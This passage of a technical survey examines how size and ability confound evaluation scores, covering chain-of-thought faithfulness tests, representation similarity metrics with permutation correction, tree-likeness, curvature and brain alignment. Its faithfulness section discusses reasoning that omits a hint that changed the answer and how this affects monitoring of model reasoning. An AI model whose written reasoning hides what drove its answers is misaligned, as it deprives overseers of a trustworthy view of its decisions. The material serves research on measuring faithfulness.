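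An accurate forecast of a score may still be too coarse for choosing a dataset. In open-sci-ref, the datasets ranked third to sixth at 1.7 billion parameters are within about 2 points of each other, and the average error in the Apple study was the same size. Their predicted order would be reliable only if the errors were similar for all four. Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to choose between datasets, and none made better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same amount of compute. Extrapolation can in principle predict that a dataset will start behind and overtake later, as MixtureVitae did, which ranking at one size can't, but so far its errors have cancelled out that advantage.

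## Chain-of-thought faithfulness: a score that rises and falls with ability

Benchmarks are meant to measure ability, but behavioural metrics meant to measure other properties may also vary with it. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is a well-documented case. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is faithful to the extent that it determines the answer. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this reasoning, which can't work if the model's answers don't depend on it. If larger models really were less faithful, this monitoring would get worse as models became more capable.

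### The same-answer test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model and checked how its answers changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. Running all these tests on every model size would have taken too much computation, so they compared sizes by measuring how often each model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They treated a match as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model would apparently have given that answer whatever it wrote.

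The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and the questions came from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On seven benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model. On six, it was the most faithful of all the models. Above 13 billion parameters, faithfulness generally fell steadily as models grew, a pattern known as inverse scaling. On addition problems, the match rate rose with model size, and at each size it was higher for easier sums.

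Lanham and colleagues suggested an explanation based on ability. A large model may already answer confidently without reasoning, while models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. Their results for the 175-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Only the task changes in those results, so size can't be responsible. The last column shows roughly how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, averaged over different cutting points.

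| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Answers changed by cutting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 11 |
| MMLU | 68 | 12 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 12 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88 | 5 |
| ARC-Easy | 96 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.94. Accuracy without reasoning closely predicts the score across all eight tasks, though the tasks also differ in type, with the top two involving the most explicit reasoning.

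### Why knowing the answer lowers the score

Suppose two models rely completely on their written reasoning, so they always give the answer it reaches, and changing its conclusion would always change the answer. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the small model gets 30% of questions right without reasoning and 60% with it, while the large model gets 90% and 95%.

Let $a$ be accuracy without reasoning, $b$ accuracy with it, and $m$ the number of options. If a model's two answers to a question are independent and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the match rate is

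$$P(\text{same answer}) = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{m-1}.$$

This gives 27% for the small model and 86% for the large one. On the same-answer test, the small model would therefore score as 73% faithful and the large one as 14%, although they rely on their reasoning equally.

In practice the two answers aren't independent. A question that is easy without reasoning is usually easy with it, which raises the match rate further. Whether or not the answers are independent, the match rate can't be lower than $a + b - 1$. A model that scores 92% both with and without reasoning must give matching answers on at least 84% of questions, so its faithfulness score can't exceed 16%.

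At the other extreme, a model that can only guess when it answers without reasoning has $a = 1/m$. The formula then gives a match rate of $1/m$, or 25% with four options, no matter how accurate the model is with reasoning.

### The replication

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the same-answer test on open models, including three Llama 2 chat models and six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences. Faithfulness peaked at 13 billion parameters in the original study, but at about 1 billion in Pythia. In Llama 2 it fell from the smallest model, at 7 billion parameters, onward, so any peak lies below that size.

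The Pythia peak turned out to have little to do with reasoning. Bentham and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the answer options appeared in a different order with and without reasoning. These are the results for ARC-Easy:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Matching answers, same order (%) | Matching answers, different order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 23 | 100 | 25 |
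| Pythia 160M | 25 | 83 | 23 |
| Pythia 410M | 25 | 91 | 26 |
| Pythia 1B | 27 | 40 | 23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 29 | 32 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24 | 34 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92 | 92 | 89 |

The smallest Pythia models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A, the 70M model scored 100% without reasoning. Always picking the same letter produces matching answers when the options stay in the same order, but not when they are reordered. With the options reordered, the match rate was close to 25% for all six Pythia models, as the formula predicts for guessing. The apparent rise in faithfulness up to 1 billion parameters was therefore mostly due to the models becoming less likely to pick the same letter every time.

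To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues divided the match rate by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Let $\tilde{x}$ be question $x$ with its options shuffled, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of questions, and $\text{Direct}$ and $\text{CoT}$ the letters the model picks without and with reasoning. The normalised score is

$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\text{Direct}(x)=\text{CoT}(x)]}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\text{Direct}(x)=\text{Direct}(\tilde{x})]}.$$

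The raw match rate had almost no linear relation to accuracy across models and benchmarks ($R^2$ = 0.025), because the weakest models tended to favour particular answer letters, which raised their scores. The normalised score was strongly related to accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74).

The formula itself produces part of that relation. For a model that always picks A, the denominator is 1. For a model that answers every question correctly, the letter stays the same only when the correct option lands in its old position, so with four options the denominator is about 0.25. Dividing by this roughly quadruples that model's score. The reordered test does not use this denominator, yet its match rate was even more closely related to accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.86).

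Bentham and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using the match rate to measure faithfulness. They reject the idea that a more accurate model must reason less faithfully, and the arithmetic supports them, since high accuracy alone forces the match rate up.

### Whether ability also changes reliance

The trend may be real even though the test is flawed, because models may rely less on their reasoning when they can recall the answer. A good way to find out is to change which answers a model can recall without changing its size.

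Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same questions in eight languages. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. On questions that mainly test knowledge, such as those about world religions, confidence fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to train on. On maths and logic questions, where recall is less useful, average reliance on the reasoning didn't increase.

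These results suggest that knowledge reduces reliance, but the evidence is incomplete. The models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the effect on knowledge questions halved and was no longer statistically significant.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence inside models. In *Reasoning Theater*, they trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probes could predict the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek-R1 models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions were similar. But for the 671-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, a much harder test, the answer became predictable only gradually, at about the same rate as it became clear from the text. They didn't compare model sizes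 on GPQA because the smaller models collapsed onto particular answer choices, much as the small Pythia models did.

The inverse scaling that Lanham and colleagues reported is therefore probably partly real on questions that large models can answer from memory, but the match rate can't show how much of it is real.

### Acknowledging a hint

A different kind of test checks whether the reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

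The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no linear relation to the logarithm of active parameters, the ones a model uses on each token ($R^2$ = 0.07). This is weak evidence that size has no effect, because the comparison includes only 11 models, with one left out because its size is undisclosed. With so few models, a correlation this small is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. The models also come from nine families with different training methods.

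Ability again predicts the score better than size does. For the 11 models of known size, Young's figures give an $R^2$ of about 0.44 between acknowledgment and accuracy on the questions without hints. The more accurate models look more faithful here, the opposite of the trend in the same-answer test.

A model's score and rank also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints in 68.3% of cases according to the main judge, which placed it seventh. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of models, gave 98.9% and placed it first. Models are also scored on different sets of answers, because the score includes only answers that a hint changed. That share ranged from 20% to 45% across models.

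### A task that needs the steps

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) designed a task that models can't solve from memory. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. There are 24 possible final arrangements, so guessing is right 4.2% of the time. The 12 models that were good at the task averaged 4.1% accuracy on four or more swaps without written steps.

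To measure reliance, Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but valid one and let the model continue. A model follows the edit if its later steps and final answer match what the remaining swaps would produce from the wrong arrangement. The study covers 25 models, including eight OLMo 2 checkpoints that all did poorly at the task. The table shows some of the other models, all post-trained except where marked.

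| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit point (%) | Followed the edit (%) | Returned to the true sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 53 | 38 | 5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93 | 85 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 91 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 85 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 73 | 2 |

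Larger models in each family followed the edit more often, so they appear to rely more on their written steps on this task. But the score also correlates almost perfectly with how often a model gets its own steps right (*r* = 0.99 across all 25 models). A model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit, however much it relies on its written steps.

The last column supports this reading. A model that ignored the edit and worked out the true arrangement would return to the true sequence, but no model did so in more than 6% of runs. The weakest models mostly made some other mistake or gave an unreadable answer. Across all runs, Qwen3 0.6B followed the edit 18% of the time and the 14B model 100%. Counting only runs that either followed the edit or returned to the true sequence, the 0.6B model followed it about 86% of the time, so the gap between the two models is much smaller.

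Xin addresses the problem by counting only the questions on which a model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 better models, larger ones still tended to follow the edit more often ($\rho$ = 0.80). This control is incomplete because a model can still make mistakes after the edit, and smaller models probably make more of them. A stronger control would give each model a correct beginning and measure how often it finishes correctly. If a small model finishes correctly from a correct beginning half the time and follows a wrong beginning half the time, the edit doesn't make it less likely to follow the steps it is given, and its low score is entirely due to mistakes.

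### Different tests, different properties

The three tests are all called tests of faithfulness, but they ask different questions:

| Test | What it measures | Expected effect of greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Whether reasoning changes the answer | Lower faithfulness, because the model is often right either way |
| Hint | Whether the reasoning mentions an influence | Unclear, but higher in Young's 12 models |
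| Edited step | Whether the answer follows from the written steps | Higher reliance, because the model can carry the edit forward |

A response can pass one faithfulness test and fail another. Suppose a hint leads a model to start a calculation from a wrong number, and changing any later step would change the answer. The response passes a test of whether the model relies on its reasoning, but it fails the hint test because the reasoning never mentions that the number came from the hint.

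Larger models also do better on tests of other kinds of explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were better at reporting the factors behind their decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Making an edit that works takes skill, so ability could explain that trend too.

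Tests that sound similar can give weakly correlated results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often models had settled on an answer by the middle of their reasoning and how well the timing of that decision matched the written text. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.048. In a small comparison on one model, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of about 0.10 to 0.30 between its own measure and several others. A trend with model size on one test is therefore little evidence of a trend on another.

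*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that drawing more answers per question changed the same-answer score. For Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 maths problems, faithfulness was 0.27 with one sample, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty. Mehta scored each sample separately and averaged the scores, so extra samples should make the average more precise without moving it. A jump this large probably comes from a fault in running or scoring the test, so the study isn't good evidence that sampling affects faithfulness. The reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing.

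### Controlling for ability

One control is to compare models of different sizes but equal ability. For the same-answer test, the models need similar accuracy both with and without reasoning, because the match rate depends on both. For the edited-step test, they need to be equally good at the steps. In Xin's results, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B get their own steps right 93% and 94% of the time, and both follow the edit 85% of the time. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 1.7B are the same size but differ greatly in ability, and their scores are far apart. Both comparisons suggest that ability matters more than size on this task.

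Matching pairs can be hard to find within one family, where size and ability usually rise together. Pairs from different families also differ in training data and design. A researcher can instead adjust the difficulty of the task, for example by giving the larger model longer sums until both models have the same accuracy without reasoning. Another option is to keep only the questions that both models get wrong without reasoning. That requires separate runs for selecting the questions and measuring the effect, because otherwise chance failures in the selection run will distort the result, as they probably did in Hakim's experiment with brief prompts.

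The other control is to choose a task on which every model is at chance without written steps. The researcher has to check this at each size, because larger models may no longer be at chance. With only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. The same-answer test is useless on a task that does meet the condition, because every model's expected match rate is $1/m$. The researcher therefore has to edit the reasoning and also measure how well each model continues from a correct beginning.

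Both controls estimate the effect of size apart from ability. In use, however, a larger model will also have its extra ability. A developer who wants to know whether people can still learn how the model reaches its answers by reading its reasoning therefore also needs the uncontrolled result on the relevant task.

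## Representation similarity: correcting for width and depth

Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them. Both differences can raise representation similarity scores, so large models can appear more similar to each other than small models do, even if their true similarity is the same.

### Three similarity metrics

A representation is the set of activations that one layer produces for a fixed list of inputs. With $n$ inputs and a layer of width $d$, it is a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Tables from two models may have different numbers of columns, but their rows match because both models process the same inputs. Similarity metrics therefore compare relations between rows, such as whether two inputs that are close together in one model are also close in the other.

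Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each column's mean. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ in one model, and $L_{ij}$ the dot product of the same rows in the other. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation doesn't change it. Large dot products count most, so a few strong directions can dominate the score. In one experiment in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), removing the strongest direction from a representation reduced its CKA with the original to 0.27.

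Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the order of distances. If $D^X_{ij}$ and $D^Y_{ij}$ are the distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two models, RSA is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho\left(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right).$$

Mutual nearest neighbours ignores distances beyond deciding which inputs are closest. Let $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

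$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and the two models typically agree on three of the ten neighbours, the score is 0.3.

### Why width raises CKA

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives two unrelated representations a positive score, and that this score grows with the ratio of width to sample size.

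A simple case shows why. Suppose every activation in both models is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The dot product of an input with itself is then about $d$ in both models. The dot product of two different inputs has a typical size of $\sqrt d$ but is as likely to be negative as positive. In the top line of the CKA formula, the products for different inputs roughly cancel, which leaves $nd^2$ from the inputs paired with themselves. Squares can't cancel, so the bottom line comes to about $nd^2 + n(n-1)d$. Dividing gives

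$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n-1+d}.$$

The baseline comes entirely from each input's similarity to itself, which is high in any model. The mutual nearest neighbours metric leaves out self-comparisons, and its baseline is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. The table applies both formulas to two unrelated isotropic representations with the widths of the Pythia models.

| Pythia model | Width | CKA, 1,001 inputs | CKA, 10,001 inputs | Mutual neighbours ($k$ = 10), 1,001 inputs |
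|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.0B and 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

If the two representations differ in width, the baseline is the geometric mean of the values for the two widths. For the 70M and 12B models with 1,001 inputs, it is $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.84}$, or 0.53.

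Width also inflates CKA when the models are similar. If $b$ is the baseline and $c$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the expected score for isotropic data is about $b + (1-b)c$. With $c = 0.25$ and 1,001 inputs, two representations of width 512 would score 0.50 and two of width 5,120 would score 0.88.

Real activations are not isotropic. They vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a representation's principal directions, the same calculation replaces $d$ with an effective dimension,

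$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

A layer of width 5,120 with an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of only 0.05 with 1,001 inputs. The table is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast for trained Pythia models. Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared trained vision models of different widths on 1,024 images, and the correction to CKA rose with the combined width of each pair ($r$ = 0.88).

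The problem is worst when a study splits its inputs into small groups. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that all the models in its main comparison solved. With five inputs and a width of 1,500, unrelated isotropic data would score above 0.99, so the reported 0.912 is almost no evidence of similarity.

Using more inputs lowers the baseline, but reaching 0.05 at width 5,120 would take about 97,000 isotropic inputs. An unbiased version of CKA removes the contribution of self-comparisons by formula. RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out self-comparisons and, like any correlation, subtracts the average. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA's baseline stayed near zero at every width.

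Another check is to reduce all representations to the same width. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) compared models' representations of matched images from two sky surveys. Agreement on neighbours rose more strongly with model size after they fitted a linear map between the two sets. The effect remained when they cut every representation to 256 dimensions, so the extra dimensions that wider representations give the map can't fully explain it.

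### Why depth raises the best match

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. As with the highest-scoring attention heads in Trott's study, this maximum tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, and deeper models have more layers to pair.

If the two models have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the search covers $M = L_A L_B$ pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated models, the expected maximum is at most

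$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ measures how much scores vary by chance, and $C$ is a constant. Comparing two 6-layer models, the depth of Pythia-70M, involves 36 pairs. Comparing two 36-layer models, the depth of Pythia-12B, involves 1,296. Since 1,296 is 36 squared, its logarithm is twice as large, and the inflation term in the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or 41%.

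If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 36 would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,296 about 3.3. These figures are upper limits on the inflation, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their scores rise and fall together.

Searching more pairs of layers raises the best score expected by chance, and the increase depends on how much the scores vary by chance. For mutual nearest neighbours with $k$ = 10 and 1,001 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.001 if the inputs vary independently. Searching 1,296 pairs instead of 36 would then raise the expected best score only from 0.012 to 0.013. With 101 inputs, the standard deviation and the increase are both about nine times as large.

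A researcher can avoid the search by choosing the layers beforehand, for example the middle layer of each model, but may then miss the best match. Choosing a layer causes similar problems for probes.

### Correcting the score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both faults with a permutation test, which estimates the baseline from the data instead of from a formula:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and take the summary to be reported, such as the maximum.
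2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that the activations for one sentence in the first model are paired with those for a random sentence in the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recalculate every layer pair and take the same summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled results together with the real one. The zero point, $\tau$, is the value 95% of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 values.
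6. Rescale the real result, $T$, so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Shuffling breaks only the match between inputs and leaves each model's width, depth and internal geometry unchanged. Any score that remains is due to chance or to the arithmetic of the metric. In the isotropic example, the raw scores are 0.50 at width 512 and 0.88 at width 5,120, with zero points near 0.34 and 0.84. The corrected scores are both about 0.25, which is the true value.

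Step 3 has to repeat the whole search because, in simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still left scores that rose with depth. The calculation takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA on one older GPU, so even 1,296 pairs take less than half a minute.

The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they include several sentences from each document, the shuffle has to preserve that grouping, or the zero point may be wrong.

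A corrected score above zero also doesn't show that training made the models alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. These are raw scores, so part of the similarity may come from width. But untrained models can also share real structure, because sentences with many words in common may get similar activations in both models. Researchers should therefore apply the same corrected metric to untrained models of each size before attributing similarity to learning.

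### Retesting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when some are trained on text and others on images. Part of their evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the matching pictures.

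Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the best match over all layers. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the language models' capability ranking, before and after the permutation correction.

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a nonlinear kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
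| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k$ = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k$ = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely disappeared in global measures, which depend on similarities among all the inputs, but remained in agreement on neighbours. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so the loss of its trend suggests that the search over layers had also contributed to it. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

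All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both kinds of metric, so the correction doesn't rule out global similarity. There is little evidence that global similarity increases with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is consistent with a modest trend.

The correction weakens the original hypothesis less than the fall in CKA might suggest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had already called their CKA trend "very weak". They relied mainly on mutual nearest-neighbour scores, which the correction barely changes.

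### What counts as local

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences. For each model, they found the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs, then measured the share of links that two models had in common. This score ignores the lengths of the links but depends on the structure of the whole dataset. After correction, the score generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours across the same 204 pairs was 0.968.

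You et al. then required distances to agree too. When a 10% difference in distance cut a link's weight by about 60%, the two scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values, and stricter settings flattened the trend with model size. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the evidence for the rest of this conclusion, because the global measure is partly local. The shortest network connecting all the inputs always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the network's 1,023 links are nearest-neighbour links, so a strong correlation with mutual nearest neighbours is unsurprising.

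How local a neighbourhood is also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the data, which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, consider a coarse measure. When they kept the number of neighbours, $k$, at 10 and raised the number of candidates to 15 million, agreement between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When $k$ grew in proportion to the number of candidates, agreement stayed stable. With a million candidates, agreement showed no trend with language-model strength at $k$ = 10, but the trend returned when $k$ was 1% of the data.

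Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data agreed much more closely. Pairs such as the 3- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.35 and 0.62 even with the larger sets of candidates. Comparisons between language models of different sizes may therefore show fine-grained agreement that comparisons between text and images lose. In either case, a neighbour score means little unless the researcher reports $k$ and $n$.

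### How agreement can be weaker locally but rise faster

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) seems to contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from each of two web datasets. They used a version of RSA that can give more weight to sentences that are close together. Agreement was about 0.10 when they counted only pairs within the nearest 0.5% of sentences, 0.31 within the nearest 20%, and 0.53 over all pairs.

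The low local score also has a baseline problem, because the method counts a pair if the two sentences are close in either model. In unrelated models, most of the selected pairs would be close in one model and at a random distance in the other, which produces a negative correlation. In an idealized case where the selected pairs are the closest overall in one model or the other, the baseline is −0.6 instead of 0. The scores of 0.10 and 0.53 therefore can't be compared directly.

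Wu and Khosla also used a gradual weighting that multiplies a factor from each model. Its baseline for unrelated models is about zero, and it also gave lower agreement for nearby sentences, so the result doesn't depend on the selection rule. Some of the remaining gap may come from the narrower range of distances among nearby sentences, because disagreements of the same size lower a correlation more when the range is narrow.

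Both findings can be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and Khosla point out that they compared local with global agreement within each pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues measured how each kind of agreement changes with capability. Suppose two small models have a local agreement of 0.10 and a global agreement of 0.50, and two large models have 0.20 and 0.50. Local agreement is lower than global agreement at both sizes, but only local agreement increases with size.

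The studies also measured different kinds of local agreement. Two models that choose the same ten neighbours for a sentence but rank them differently by distance would get a perfect score on mutual nearest neighbours and a low one on local RSA. Gröger and colleagues found no reliable agreement on exact distances between close neighbours, which fits the low local scores among language models.

### Tree-likeness and size

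Some metrics describe the geometry of a single model, so they don't require matching inputs or layers between models. How they change with model size can still depend on the task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured whether the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree.

Four points can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs, then sort the sums as $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le s_{(3)}$. The departure from a tree is

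$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{(3)} - s_{(2)}\right),$$

which is zero for any four points on a tree. Yang and colleagues divide an estimate of $\delta$ from 2,000 sets of four tokens by the largest distance between tokens, so that models with larger activations don't automatically score higher. The table shows median scores for the final layer of two sizes of Qwen2.5, where a lower score means more tree-like. The last column gives the change between the same two sizes of a version specialized for maths.

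| Prompts | 1.5B | 7B | Change | Change, maths version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.526 | 0.549 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.655 | 0.676 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.670 | 0.648 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.655 | 0.604 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The larger general model is less tree-like on maths and code but more tree-like on the other two sets of prompts. The larger maths model is less tree-like on all four. A study that used only one set of prompts could have reported a trend in either direction. Scores also differed more between model families than between model sizes. On TruthfulQA, one Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.405, while the 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 0.624.

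The published scores can't come from the published formula, however. The triangle inequality limits $\delta$ to half the largest distance, so the ratio can't exceed 0.5, but every score in the table is above 0.5, and scores in the middle layers reach 0.995. If the actual calculation only rescaled the ratio, the reversal between sets of prompts would remain, but someone needs to check the code before using the scores to judge which model is more tree-like.

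### Curvature and brain alignment

In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report an effect that is consistent only in a larger model. They used activations from four Pythia models to predict brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Brain alignment is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. They also measured curvature, the average angle by which a model's activations change direction from one token to the next.

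Curvature fell and brain alignment rose during training, so the two had a strong negative correlation at every model size. That could happen even if they were unrelated, because both change with training. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of curvature after controlling for training step and for stable differences between layers. They did this for five language areas of the brain and for the language network as a whole.

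| Model | Median correlation | Median effect after controls | Negative effects, out of 6 | Significant effects, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −0.79 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 160M | −0.84 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 410M | −0.91 | −0.15 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.0B | −0.93 | −0.33 | 6 | 4 |

Without the controls, the link between low curvature and brain alignment would appear to hold at every model size, but with them it is consistent only at 1 billion parameters, and most of the estimates at 160 million have the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues conclude that greater capacity stabilizes the link.

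Models with fewer layers provide fewer data points, so low statistical power could explain a lack of significant results in small models. It can't easily explain the difference between the two largest models, because the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1.0B model has only 16.

The stronger reason for caution is that the clearest result comes from a single run of Pythia-1.0B, the irregular model that Wang, Tang and Qi left out of their comparisons. Repeating the analysis on the 1.4B model would show whether the effect extends beyond Pythia-1.0B.

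## Scores for feature explanations

Representation similarity shows how alike two layers are, but not what either represents. To find that out, researchers split a layer's activations into parts called features and ask a language model to describe each one. The scores for both steps can change with model size even if the features are no easier or harder to understand.

### How sparse autoencoders work

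Single neurons are awkward to explain because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, the SAE calculates a strength for each of its $n$ features, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths:

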